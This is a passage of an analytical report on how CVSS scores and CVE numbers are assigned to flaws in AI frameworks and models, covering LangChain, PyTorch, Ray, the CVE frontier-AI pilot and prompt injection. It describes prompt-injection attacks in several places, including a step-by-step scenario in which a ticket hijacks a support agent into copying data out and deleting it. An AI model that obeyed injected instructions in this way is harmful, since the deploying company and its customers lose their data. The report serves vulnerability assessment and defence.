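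The constants reflect judgments about severity rather than physical measurements. FIRST's working group sorted combinations of metric values into severity bands, using real vulnerabilities as a guide, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those bands. The group accepted errors of up to 0.5 points, and FIRST notes that a combination meant to be High may therefore score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. GitHub scored the LangChain flaw at 9.3, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether the group would have considered this combination Critical.

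Many users will never see that the score is disputed. NVD added its vector on 13 January 2026, three weeks after GitHub published the advisory. In August 2026, OSV's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, still listed only the 9.3 score. A company that fixes Critical flaws immediately and High ones on its regular schedule would treat this flaw differently depending on which database its tools use.

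### The assumption behind Scope

Scope depends on the boundary between security authorities, FIRST's term for any mechanism that controls who may access which resources, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox. To choose a Scope value for a library, the analyst has to imagine the program around it and where that program's authority ends.

Several of FIRST's examples support NVD's choice of Unchanged for Scope. In the example of a PDF reader that exposes other files, Scope is Unchanged because the reader has no access controls separate from the operating system's. LangChain is similar because it is a library inside a larger program that can already read its own environment variables. FIRST also treats a web application and its database as one unit if they share credentials. Scope is also Unchanged in FIRST's example of a web server that reveals its administrator's password.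 A stolen access key might open an account with another company, but following the password example, an analyst should count the disclosure, not what the attacker might do with the key later.

GitHub's choice also has some support from an example FIRST gives, a web application that lets people read and change only the files in its own folders. If a flaw lets an attacker open unrelated operating system files, Scope is Changed because the attacker has crossed the application's own boundary. A public chatbot is similar because it accepts text from visitors but gives them no access to the machine. The comparison is weaker if the stolen secret is the key the chatbot uses to reach its model, since that key is closely related to the application. Secrets for other systems in the environment would make the comparison stronger, as would a forged object that can send requests to private services that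 trust the chatbot's server.

Scoring the scope as Changed (C), as GitHub's vector does, therefore assumes a surrounding system that enforces its own boundary and keeps something belonging to another authority within the attacker's reach. Scoring it as Unchanged (U) treats the application and its secrets as a single unit. GitHub's advisory describes no such boundary, so on the facts it gives, Unchanged fits FIRST's examples better. Changed is defensible as a worst case, but an analyst who chooses it should describe the system they have in mind.

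NVD's entry for the LangChain flaw does not explain its choice either, but NVD has given reasons when it changed GitHub's Scope value for other flaws. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 12/23/2025* (NVD, 2025) gives the reason for one such change as "No identification of security boundaries being crossed," and *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 01/06/2026* (NVD, 2026) repeats it for a different flaw. If NVD reasoned the same way here, it chose the lower value because the published information was incomplete. Under the library rule, analysts should instead fill such gaps with the reasonable worst case. The two approaches will often produce different scores for libraries, because a library's advisory can rarely describe what is across a boundary in someone else's application.

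CVSS 4.0 would make the disagreement easier to see. It has no Scope metric, so GitHub would have to score any harm to other systems under the three subsequent-system metrics, and the vector would show whether that harm was to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

### Red Hat's score and its description

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* gives the same vector and score as GitHub but describes a more serious flaw. Red Hat says remote attackers can "achieve arbitrary code execution", meaning they can run any code they like inside the application. They could normally then change the application's data and shut it down, so Integrity and Availability would both be High, but Red Hat's vector has Integrity at Low and Availability at None. With both at High, the score would be 9.8 if Scope is Unchanged and 10.0 if it is Changed.

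Cyata's findings explain how both descriptions could arise. One of the objects an attacker can forge is a prompt template in Jinja2, a format that can contain executable code. Loading the template does not run the code, but the code runs if the application later fills in the template. Cyata suspected that loading alone might be enough to run code but had not confirmed a way to do it. GitHub's advisory also warns that Jinja2 templates can execute code, but it does not list code execution among the flaw's impacts. The fixed version blocks Jinja2 templates by default.

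Whether code execution belongs in the base score depends on which use of LangChain the analyst assumes. If an attacker hides a template in a message's metadata, the application has no obvious reason to fill it in. But an application that downloads a shared prompt from LangChain Hub probably intends to use it, and GitHub lists loading untrusted objects from the Hub among the twelve exposed uses. If an analyst treats that application as the reasonable worst case, they could justify High for all three impacts. But FIRST tells analysts to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve, and Cyata demonstrated the theft of secrets more firmly than the execution of code, so GitHub's lower values are the safer reading of the evidence. Red Hat's text and vector, however, cannot describe the same worst case.

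### The JavaScript version of the flaw

LangChain's JavaScript library had nearly the same flaw, numbered CVE-2025-68665. Its saving method, `toJSON()`, did not escape the reserved key either, and its loading code also read secrets from the environment unless a developer prevented it. GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction* (2025) gives the JavaScript flaw the same vector as the Python one, except that Integrity is None instead of Low.

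This difference reduces the ISS from 0.6568 to 0.56 and the impact from 4.717 to 3.993. After the multiplier, the result is 8.510, which rounds up to 8.6. One metric therefore accounts for the whole 0.7-point gap between the two flaws.

GitHub does not explain why the Integrity values differ, but the two libraries limit forged objects differently. The Python library could build any suitable class from its trusted packages, while the JavaScript library builds only classes in an import map, a list that the application supplies. The standard map covers basic types such as messages, prompts and documents, and GitHub says this design limits what an attacker can reach.

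That supports a lower value but doesn't fully justify None. Developers can add their own classes to the map, and GitHub warns that forged objects could trigger file operations in JavaScript too. Under the library rule, an analyst could reasonably assume an application with a longer map and set Integrity to Low, which would give both flaws a score of 9.3.

The JavaScript fix also limits how deeply saved data can be nested, because extremely nested data could crash a program. GitHub still scored Availability as None. It describes the limit as additional hardening, so the score appears to cover only the missing escape and its consequences.

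NVD disagreed with GitHub about this flaw too, and on more than Scope. NVD's *FKIE_CVE-2025-68665* (2025) records its vector with Scope Unchanged and Integrity High, which gives 9.1:

| Flaw | Scorer | Scope | Integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, CVE-2025-68664 | GitHub | Changed | Low | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Python, CVE-2025-68664 | NVD | Unchanged | Low | 8.2 (High) |
| JavaScript, CVE-2025-68665 | GitHub | Changed | None | 8.6 (High) |
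| JavaScript, CVE-2025-68665 | NVD | Unchanged | High | 9.1 (Critical) |

In its entry, NVD doesn't explain why it rates the integrity impact as High in JavaScript and Low in Python. The published descriptions suggest the opposite, since the JavaScript library restricts forged objects more tightly. In the CVE record, MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA separately rates the technical impact of the JavaScript flaw as "partial", which fits a limited integrity impact better than a High one. A company that uses both libraries and fixes the highest score first would start with the Python flaw if it followed GitHub and with the JavaScript flaw if it followed NVD.

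## When a dangerous deployment counts as reasonable

GitHub and NVD scored the LangChain flaws differently, but they agreed that the exposed applications were worth scoring. Suppliers of some other AI frameworks dispute even that, arguing that nobody should run their software in the way the attack requires. If the CNA accepts this argument, the flaw gets no CVE number and usually no score.

CVSS 4.0 offers little help with these disputes, because FIRST dropped the version 3.1 passage that excluded configurations a vendor had ruled out. The decision therefore falls mostly to the CNA, which must determine that a vulnerability exists before it assigns a CVE number. The CNA relies mainly on the product's default settings, its documentation and the ways people commonly use it.

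### Defaults and documentation

The CVE Program covers default settings in section 4.1.3 of its rules for CNAs. The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026.

| Situation | Does it count as a vulnerability? |
|---|---|
| A default setting lets an attacker exploit the product directly | It should |
| A default setting has surprising or poorly documented effects on security | It should |
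| A default configuration is consistently well documented and widely known | The CNA may decide that it does not |
| An authorised user makes a well-documented or commonly understood change from the default | It should not |
| The supplier changes a default in order to fix a vulnerability | It should, because the CNA should accept the supplier's view |

Defaults matter because they affect everyone who installs a product and doesn't change its settings. A non-default setting affects only the people who choose it, and they can learn the risk first if it is clearly documented.

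CVSS treats defaults differently from settings a developer chooses. LangChain's serialization flaw would probably have scored the same if the setting that exposed secrets had been off by default. But a CNA could then have taken into account the developer's choice to turn it on, at least for the part of the problem caused by the setting rather than the missing escape.

The situations in the table can overlap. For example, a default can allow direct exploitation and also be well documented, and the CVE Program does not state which should take precedence. It expects these decisions to need judgment and to cause more disputes than most. A CNA must make a reasonable effort to understand the defaults and should consider common uses as well as documentation. If it still can't decide, it should assign a number.

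If a supplier says that its product has a vulnerability, CNAs should agree, but there is no equivalent rule for when a supplier says that its product has none. A supplier's warning against a dangerous use is therefore evidence that the CNA has to weigh along with everything else.

### PyTorch's safe loading mode

PyTorch is a library for building and running neural networks. Its function `torch.load` opens saved models, many of which use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions to run code. A malicious pickle file can therefore give its author control of the program that opens it. PyTorch's restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, is meant to load a model's weights without running code hidden in the file.

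PyTorch's *Security Policy* describes loading a file with `weights_only=True` as "secure to our knowledge", but says this exposes more to attack than using safetensors, a simpler file format. It also says that untrusted files must never be loaded with `weights_only=False`.

The researcher Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could run code even in the restricted mode. In GitHub's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), he argues that this is a vulnerability because people used the restricted mode to protect themselves from the known dangers of the unrestricted one. The flaw became CVE-2025-32434, and PyTorch fixed it in version 2.6.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.3. The exploitability part of the vector is `AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N`. The rest rates all three kinds of harm to the vulnerable system as High and harm to other systems as None.

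A malicious file can do the same damage in the unrestricted mode, but PyTorch does not consider that a vulnerability because it warns users about it, even though this mode was the default until version 2.6.0. Under the current CNA rules, the old default could count as a vulnerability because it allowed direct exploitation, or it could be excluded because the danger was well known.

The CVE Program does not count general-purpose code written to do harm as a vulnerability, so the CVE number belongs to the function that loads the malicious file, not to the file.

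### Whether a file from a public hub is a network attack

GitHub's vector describes an attacker who works over a network and needs nobody's help. FIRST's guidance bases the attack vector on which program receives the file. The distance the file has travelled doesn't determine the attack vector, even though many developers get models from public hubs such as Hugging Face and the attacker may therefore be far away.

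Three ordinary uses of `torch.load` lead to three different scores under version 3.1, assuming that the malicious file gives its author full control of the program:

| Deployment | Attack Vector | User Interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosting service automatically loads models that strangers upload | Network | None | 9.8 |
| A person selects a model in an application, which downloads and loads it | Network | Required | 8.8 |
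| A developer saves a model from a hub and later opens it in a separate program | Local | Required | 7.8 |

An attack that uses a model file from a public hub is therefore not a network attack just because the file came from the internet. GitHub's vector fits the hosting service, but the advisory does not mention such a service, so a developer reading it cannot tell that the score is based on a use of PyTorch quite unlike their own.

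The hosting service is still a reasonable worst case. A company that must open strangers' models needs a safe way to do so, and PyTorch's documentation described one. The maintainers did recommend running untrusted models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage, so a careful company would have had a second defence. But under the library rule, analysts must assume high privileges where they are possible. It also would not have been strange for a company to rely on the restricted mode alone, and PyTorch made that dangerous deployment easier to foresee by calling the mode secure.

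Malicious models have also appeared on public hubs. The Hacker News reported two on Hugging Face that would connect the victim's computer to an address the attacker controls. They appeared to be demonstrations of the technique, not part of an active campaign.

A later flaw in the same loading mode received a lower score. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025) gives the 2025 flaw 9.8 under CVSS version 3.1, with no user interaction. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) gives the newer one 8.8, and only the User Interaction metric differs. The newer flaw, which Zhou also found, corrupts the program's memory, and according to GitHub's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), an attacker would have to convince a user to load the file. An attacker using the 2025 flaw would also have to do this when a developer opens the file, and a hosting service that loads files automatically would be exposed to both flaws. The published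 descriptions give no reason to assume a different deployment for each flaw.

Google made different assumptions about a similar flaw in Keras, another library for neural networks. CVE-2025-1550 let a malicious model file run code even when Keras's `safe_mode` setting was on. NVD's *CVE-2025-1550 Detail* shows Google's CVSS 4.0 score of 7.3 and notes that NVD's own score does not match it. AKAOMA's *CVE-2025-1550 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2025) reproduces NVD's CVSS 3.1 vector, which gives 9.8.

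| Assumption about the Keras flaw | Google | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Local | Network |
| Privileges Required | Low | None |
| User Interaction | Active | None |
| Harm to other systems | High | None (Scope Unchanged) |

Google apparently had in mind a person opening a file on their own machine, while NVD's values fit an automatic service. Google's vector is milder overall, but it includes serious harm to other systems. The two scores come from different versions of CVSS, so the 2.5-point gap is only a rough comparison. The vectors show more clearly that the two organisations imagined different deployments, and the library's users might plausibly have either.

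### Ray and the trusted network

Ray, a framework from Anyscale, spreads machine-learning work across a cluster of computers. Users send it jobs through a programming interface, and Ray runs the code they contain. In the affected versions, this interface did not require a login, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the cluster.

Researchers at the security company Bishop Fox reported this in 2023, and it became CVE-2023-48022. The official CVE record, MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), includes Anyscale's reply that the report is irrelevant because the company's documentation says Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. Both this record and NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) show a "disputed" tag.

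CISA later added a score of 9.8 to the record. MITRE, which assigned the CVE number, gave no score. CISA assumed that anyone on the internet can reach the interface, which is the deployment Anyscale says nobody should have.

Some organisations used the dangerous deployment anyway. Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* reports that attackers have exploited the flaw since September 2023, a month after Bishop Fox discovered it, but CISA's March 2024 assessment lists only demonstration code. The CVE record now links to accounts of an attack campaign called ShadowRay.

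Under the current rules, a CNA could argue either way about Ray. The interface had no login by default, and a default that enables direct exploitation should count as a vulnerability. But Anyscale documented the design, and a CNA may exclude a default that is consistently documented and widely known. Exposing Ray to the internet might also count as a documented change by an authorised user. The attacks suggest that the warning was less widely known, or less widely followed, than Anyscale's position requires. A CNA can consider this because it is supposed to look at common uses as well as the manual.

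Ray would still score high under CVSS 3.1 if an analyst partly accepted Anyscale's position. If the attacker must already be on the controlled network, Attack Vector becomes Adjacent and the score falls from 9.8 to 8.8. Anyscale could answer that everyone on that network is supposed to be able to run jobs, so running one violates no security policy and there is no vulnerability to score.

PyTorch's maintainers take the same position on its features for distributed computing. They say these features accept connections from anywhere and run whatever work arrives without checking it. Anyone with network access can therefore run code with the same privileges as the person using PyTorch. The maintainers say they left out authorisation for performance reasons, and they do not consider this behaviour a vulnerability.

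FIRST's advice on firewalls supports CISA's choice of Network. If an organisation is confident that outsiders cannot reach a system, FIRST allows it to change Attack Vector to Adjacent in its own environmental score. A closed network therefore lowers the score only for organisations that have one.

Anyscale has since added an access-token login to Ray in version 2.52.0, which the official record describes as optional. If Anyscale had changed the default to fix a vulnerability, the rules would have called for CNAs to treat the old default as a vulnerability. Anyscale instead gave users a safer way to run Ray without conceding the dispute.

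Expectations can also change after a supplier has chosen a design. The CVE Program allows a CNA to recognise a new vulnerability when attitudes shift, and gives the example of network protocols that send data unencrypted, many of which people once accepted as normal. An interface that runs code without a login could come to be considered a vulnerability too, even if its documentation clearly describes this behaviour.

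### LangChain chains that run code

Some LangChain components run code that a model has written. One of the first to cause concern was LLMMathChain, which answered math questions. A chain is a fixed series of steps that usually includes a call to a model. In LLMMathChain, the model turned the user's question into Python code, which LangChain ran to get the answer.

A user could ask for something other than arithmetic. If the model wrote code that read files or deleted data, LangChain ran that too. The flaw was listed as CVE-2023-29374 in April 2023, with a score of 9.8. The score is based on an application that accepts questions from strangers and runs the resulting code with enough privileges to cause serious harm.

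That deployment is easy to foresee because the chain was built to answer users' questions. A developer could also easily miss the danger, since someone adding a calculator to a chatbot might not expect it to let every visitor run programs. LangChain's maintainers fixed the problem by replacing the general Python interpreter with numexpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions, so the chain could still do arithmetic without needing to run arbitrary code.

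This solution did not suit PALChain, another LangChain component, because its main function was to run code. It asked a model to write a short Python program to solve a problem and then ran the program. In July 2023, LangChain began moving PALChain and other risky chains from its main package to a separate one called `langchain_experimental`. The move made the risk clearer to developers, but the code remained dangerous. Later that year, PALChain received another CVE number after someone found a way around its restrictions on what the generated program could do.

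LangChain later required developers to set an option named `allow_dangerous_code` before they could use PALChain. This fits the CNA rules better than a warning in a manual, because the safe value is the default and a developer must make a deliberate, clearly labelled change to accept the risk. If an application then runs harmful code written by a model, a CNA has good grounds to treat this as the application's problem. A flaw that let an attacker turn the option on would be different, because the developer would not have made that choice.

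### The pilot for frontier AI companies

AI models now find software flaws faster than many maintainers can check them. In 2026, the CVE Program created a six-month trial role that lets the companies building the most advanced models assign CVE numbers to flaws their systems discover. *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out the program's rules for the role. The program will review the trial when it ends.

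Participants must provide evidence that others can reproduce, and a person must check each finding. They may not assign a number if the product's supplier is itself a CNA. Otherwise, they must contact the supplier and can assign a number after 72 hours if nobody else has.

The company must also consider how people are likely to deploy the product. Even if nothing technical prevents someone from setting it up so that untrusted input can reach the flaw, the company must not assign a number if that setup is "unsupported or lacks meaningful real-world security relevance".

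The program also suggests questions that participants could ask their models. One is whether an environment that allows the attack is "guaranteed or even likely". Another is whether untrusted data that reaches the flaw could also have many other effects that are more obvious but less severe. If so, the setup may be so plainly unsafe that few people would choose it. A third is whether the real fault is that the function was exposed by default.

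These tests are narrower than FIRST's, which covers any deployment an experienced analyst could foresee, whether or not it is likely. An unusual but foreseeable deployment could therefore justify a high CVSS score for a flaw that never receives one, because the pilot's test excludes the flaw first. The likelihood question is only a suggestion, but the rule against assigning numbers is a minimum requirement.

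The table below applies that requirement to each case above, as if a participating company had found the flaw and could otherwise assign it a number.

| Flaw | Deployment that exposes it | Supplier's position on that deployment | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's restricted loading mode | A service loads strangers' models | Described the mode as secure | Assign |
| Ray's job interface | Anyone on the internet can reach it | Unsupported | Do not assign |
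| LangChain's LLMMathChain | A chatbot answers strangers' questions | Ordinary use of the chain | Assign |
| LangChain's PALChain, with the dangerous option on | A chatbot runs code written for strangers | Requires the developer to accept the risk | Do not assign |

Ray is the troubling result. Attackers have exploited it, so it is clearly relevant in practice, but the pilot's requirement excludes setups that are "unsupported *or*" irrelevant, and Anyscale does not support the exposed setup. The suggested question about more obvious effects would also give the wrong answer, because it makes an exposed cluster seem too careless to be plausible, although such clusters existed. According to Wiz, anyone who can reach the interface can delete existing jobs as well as submit new ones.

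The pilot supplements the CNA rules, so a participant would have to reconcile the two. The CVE Program says that CNAs "should" treat directly exploitable defaults as vulnerabilities and "should" assign a number when they remain unsure. These are recommendations, so they allow the pilot's stricter test. In doubtful cases, though, the pilot favours not assigning a number, while the general rules favour assigning one.

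### How much a supplier's warning should count

The strongest reason for the pilot's filter is the number of reports. At a CVE Program (2026) forum on 30 July, some participants described a tenfold or greater increase. They complained of duplicates, false positives and reports that ignored what a product was designed to trust. Many incorrect reports now look professional, so they take longer to reject. The participants chose to attend, and nearly half worked on receiving or checking reports, so they may have felt the increase more than most.

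Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that AI-assisted reports can overstate severity, especially when someone asks a model for a score without making it work through the criteria. The worst-case rule could make this worse, because a model can nearly always describe some program that would expose a library to the internet with high privileges. Each such report takes up a maintainer's time, and a test for realistic use would remove many of them.

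Suppliers also need a way to state what their software is for. A tool that runs code will run harmful code if someone lets strangers use it, and users would learn little from a CVE number for every such tool. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, argued at the forum that anyone assessing a report should consider the project's own security policy. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said such policies can also help AI systems produce better findings.

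But this gives the supplier much control over the result. A supplier can easily add a sentence to its security policy, and it benefits if fewer of its flaws receive CVE numbers. If AI systems use that policy to decide what to report, the sentence could suppress findings before any independent person sees them. This can happen even when the supplier sincerely intends its software for closed networks, if many of its customers run it elsewhere.

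PyTorch's security policy contains a broad exclusion. It states that none of the topics in its section on secure use are vulnerabilities in PyTorch, and those topics include untrusted models and the restricted loading mode. Read literally, the policy would have excluded CVE-2025-32434. PyTorch fixed the flaw and GitHub assigned it a CVE number, which was sensible, but a model told to follow the policy might have discarded the finding.

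Excluding a flaw also does more damage than scoring it too high. The maker of a product that contains the library can lower a score that is too high, even to 0, but tools that search for known vulnerabilities may never alert that maker to a flaw without a CVE number. People who run the software in the unsupported way most need a warning and are the least likely to get one.

A disputed record is a compromise between these outcomes. The CVE Program requires an explanation for each dispute, and its members must show the explanation and the disputed status when they display the record. People who look up the Ray flaw can therefore read Anyscale's objection and decide whether it applies to them. However, everyone else has another record to process.

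This compromise would be more useful if participants followed the pilot's recommendation to record the configuration, exposure and login conditions that an attack needs. The CVE Program suggests fields in the CVE record that could hold them. FIRST asks analysts to explain the same kind of assumption when they score a library. If a record stated that a flaw mattered only on servers open to the internet, most users could dismiss it quickly, and those running such servers would still see it.

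A supplier's warning deserves the most weight when the software also enforces it, as LangChain did with `allow_dangerous_code`, and less when the unsafe behaviour is the default and users must find the warning themselves. Evidence of widespread exposure or real attacks should outweigh the warning. The pilot could achieve most of this by excluding a deployment only if it is both unsupported and irrelevant in practice. That rule would let Ray qualify for a number but exclude a far-fetched setup that nobody uses.

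The six-month review will have trouble measuring how often the current wording excludes something important, because the pilot does not require participants to keep a list of the findings they decide not to number. The program would need that list to compare those findings with later attacks.

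## Applying the rule to weaknesses of base models

A base model is a shared component, so an analyst could try to score it as FIRST says to score a library, by imagining a reasonable worst-case deployment. ("Base" in "base model" has nothing to do with the base score.)

Flaws in the code that loads a model, like the one in PyTorch's restricted mode, are ordinary software flaws, but weaknesses in how the model behaves are harder to score. The main example is prompt injection, which works because a model receives its developer's instructions and outside text in one stream and cannot reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the rest.

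### One weakness in two deployments

Suppose two companies use the same version of the same model, so both deployments are equally susceptible to prompt injection.

The first company runs a public chatbot that answers questions about its opening hours. The chatbot has no tools, its instructions contain no secrets, and each visitor sees only their own conversation. A visitor can make the model ignore its instructions and write a poem, but doing so gives them no data or access and affects nobody else.

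The second company runs a support agent that reads tickets from strangers and works on them unattended. The agent has a shell, so it can run commands on its machine, and it holds credentials for the company's cloud account and customer database. An attack could go as follows:

1. The attacker submits a ticket with instructions disguised as part of an error report.
2. The model takes the instructions as its task and runs the commands they contain.
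3. The commands copy the machine's files to the attacker's server, then alter or delete the originals.
4. Further commands use the agent's credentials to do the same in the cloud account and the database.

The two deployments have the same exploitability values under CVSS 4.0 and opposite impact values:

| Metrics | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | `AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N` | `AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N` |
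| Harm to the vulnerable system | `VC:N/VI:N/VA:N` | `VC:H/VI:H/VA:H` |
| Harm to subsequent systems | `SC:N/SI:N/SA:N` | `SC:H/SI:H/SA:H` |
| Score | 0 | 10.0 |

FIRST's limit on impact excludes what an attacker might do later with a stolen password. The limit doesn't lower the agent's score, because the agent can already reach the other systems and the injected commands harm them during the attack. If an analyst counted only the harm to the agent's own machine, the score would be 9.3.

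Agents like this exist. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a vulnerability database, lists a flaw in Context7, a service that supplies documentation to AI coding agents. An attacker could put instructions in a field that Context7 passed on to those agents. When an agent made a routine request for documentation, the instructions could make it send credentials to the attacker and delete files on the user's machine.

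The chatbot's score of 0 depends on small details and can rise without any change to the model. If the company lets the chatbot summarize web pages, an attacker can hide text in a page that makes the model mislead whoever asks for the summary. Under version 3.1, an analyst could rate that as Low harm to integrity with user interaction required, which scores 4.3.

### Why the worst case cannot rank models

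An analyst who applied the library rule to the model would choose the agent as the reasonable worst case, since companies connect models to shells and credentials. The model's base score would then be 10.0.

The same reasoning applies to almost any other model that can follow instructions and use tools. Suppose one model follows half of the injected instructions it reads and another follows one in a hundred. Both get the same vector and score, even though a company choosing a model for its support agent would want to know about this difference. Even if the analyst rated attack complexity as High for the more resistant model under version 3.1, it would score 9.0, which is still Critical. Only models that cannot drive an agent, such as a small message classifier, would clearly score lower.

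Choosing another reading of "reasonable" would still leave the models tied. If analysts assumed a common deployment instead of the most dangerous foreseeable one, they might picture a simple chatbot and score every model near 0.

A worst-case score works better for an image library than for a base model because most image libraries don't have the flaw being scored. Someone who sees a 9.3 for one version of one library learns that this version is dangerous and that others may be safe. Nearly every model is vulnerable to prompt injection, so neither the weakness nor its score distinguishes one model from another. A product maker could still rescore the 10.0 for its own application, but the original score would give it no more information than a general warning. Researchers have built separate severity scales for jailbreaks and agents, partly because CVSS fits them poorly.

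### Scoring an attack that works only some of the time

A prompt injection may work on one attempt and fail on the next, whereas a conventional exploit usually works against every vulnerable copy of a program. CVSS has no metric for an attack's success rate.

The rate also depends on how often the attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

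```
P = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can send only one email has a 1% chance of succeeding. An attacker who can send a chatbot 100 messages has a 63% chance, and 500 messages raise it to over 99%. These figures assume that attempts are independent. Real attempts are not fully independent, since an attack that fails with one wording will often fail with similar ones, but attackers can also learn from their failures. The difficulty of an attack in a given deployment therefore depends on whether the operator limits or notices repeated attempts, as well as on the success rate measured in a laboratory.

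Analysts have to score a model's unreliability with metrics that FIRST designed for other obstacles. Under version 3.1, unreliability could justify rating Attack Complexity as High, as it could for the LangChain flaw when the attack goes through the model. Under version 4.0, Attack Requirements fits better, because an unreliable model resembles a race condition in that the attacker may have to try several times before succeeding.

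Published scores follow no common practice. The table lists three flaws from the same GCVE page, each scored by the organisation that assigned its CVE number.

| Product | What the attacker could do | Complexity values | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, a platform for software development | Make an AI agent run commands in other users' names | AC:L | 7.3 | None given |
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for AI agents | Run Python code on the agent's machine without a person's consent | AC:H in 3.1, AC:L and AT:P in 4.0 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
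| MoviePilot, an open-source media manager | Run commands on the machine through text in a web page or torrent | AC:L and AT:N | 8.8 | 8.7 |

Amazon's record does not explain its values, so they may reflect something other than the model's unreliability. By contrast, vuln.today's *CWE 1427* lists a flaw in the AI assistant OpenHuman with High attack complexity and says one practical limit on the attack is that the model does not always comply with the injected text.

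The choice affects the score much more under CVSS 3.1 than under version 4.0. If Amazon had chosen the values for an easier attack, its score would have risen from 8.1 to 9.8 under version 3.1, but only from 9.2 to 9.3 under version 4.0. An analyst using version 4.0 can therefore record that an attack is unreliable and barely change the score.

### Missing patches and unclear versions

Users can usually install a fix for a conventional flaw. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, point out that fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. Some weaknesses affect every model of a similar type and may have no solution with current technology.

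Cattell and Ghosh also note that people expect models to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one message is of little use, because the filter's maker already knows it misses some. A report of an easy, repeatable way to get any message past the filter is much more useful. By the same logic, a single reply that obeys an injected instruction is weak evidence of a flaw specific to one model, while a method that consistently produces such replies is stronger evidence.

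Under the CVE Program's rules, CNAs should assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities whether or not a fix exists. Identifying the affected product is a bigger obstacle than the lack of a patch. Most people use models as online services, and Cattell and Ghosh observe that users often can't see which version they are using or reproduce a problem after the provider has fixed it. A CVE record may identify a product by date instead of version, so a CNA could list a hosted model as affected until a certain day. But customers couldn't check whether the provider had changed the model on that day, and they would have nothing to install.

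A weakness in a downloadable model may need more than one CVE number. Under rule 4.2.13, products share a number only if they share the vulnerable code. A CNA that is unsure whether they do should assign different numbers.

Suppose a developer releases a model and other people publish a thousand fine-tuned copies. Each copy's weights derive from the original's, but fine-tuning has changed them, and weights are not code in the usual sense. A CNA that treats inherited weights as shared code would assign one CVE ID to the whole family, while a CNA that is unsure might assign a thousand. Two models trained separately by different companies share no weights, so each would need its own ID for essentially the same weakness.

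The CVE Program may soon apply stricter rules to such decisions. In September 2026, the CVE Board (2026), which oversees the program, began preparing to make the recommended parts of its rules on one vulnerability per CVE number mandatory. A record titled "prompt injection in model X" could then be hard to defend if it covered several attacks that the developer could fix separately. It is often unclear whether two attack prompts exploit one weakness in a model or two, since training against one prompt may or may not stop the other.

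### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that assigning a CVE number to a model is nearly always a mistake. NVIDIA divides most proposed model CVEs into three groups: flaws in the software around the model, tampering in the supply chain, and statistical behaviour common to machine learning. It would give CVE numbers to the first group, handle most of the second through supply-chain security, and expect application developers to guard against the third.

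NVIDIA suggests asking two questions about any proposed CVE for a model. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property? Is the problem specific enough to this model that a CVE number would help users find and fix it? NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases.

It applies this reasoning to several kinds of attack. Copying a model by sending it many queries exploits a service that allows too many queries or reveals too much in its answers. Extracting training data exploits ordinary model behaviour, which operators can limit by monitoring queries or developers can limit by using privacy-protecting training methods. When a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) succeeds, NVIDIA blames the application for failing to detect or contain it.

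Cattell and Ghosh describe an early CVE that fits this approach well, CVE-2019-20634, which covers a flaw in Proofpoint's email filter. Proofpoint returned the model's exact outputs, which made the model easier to copy. The company fixed the service around the model by revealing less information, and did not change the model's basic behaviour.

NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an application's input. The database runs the commands as designed, so the fault lies with the application that passed them on. The comparison works well for assigning responsibility but less well for finding remedies. A developer can prevent most SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately. Models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data, so a developer can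 limit the damage from prompt injection but can't fix its cause in the same way.

The answer to NVIDIA's first question also depends on the model's intended function. If the function is to compute an output from an input, a model that follows an injected instruction is working as intended. But if a developer trained and advertised the model to prioritize the customer's instructions over text in documents, following an instruction injected in a document is a failure. NVIDIA's summary of the CVE definition also omits the second half, which covers violations of a security policy. A published promise about whose instructions a model follows could be such a policy.

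The second question is harder for supporters of model CVEs to answer. General susceptibility to prompt injection fails this test, because a CVE number would only restate what people already know about all models. A particular string that reliably defeated one version of one model but not the next might pass.

### OpenAI's exclusions and rule 4.2.3

OpenAI (2025) is a CNA for its own products. Its policy of 20 November 2025 excludes what it calls model safety vulnerabilities, which include jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and ways around OpenAI's content policies. OpenAI asks people to report these through other channels. The policy does not mention prompt injection by name.

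The policy appears to cover an injection that makes ChatGPT leak a user's private data, since it includes flaws that could compromise data confidentiality. The injection still might not get a CVE number, because OpenAI generally does not assign them to problems on its own servers. It assigns them mainly to flaws in software it distributes, including flaws that users must act to fix.

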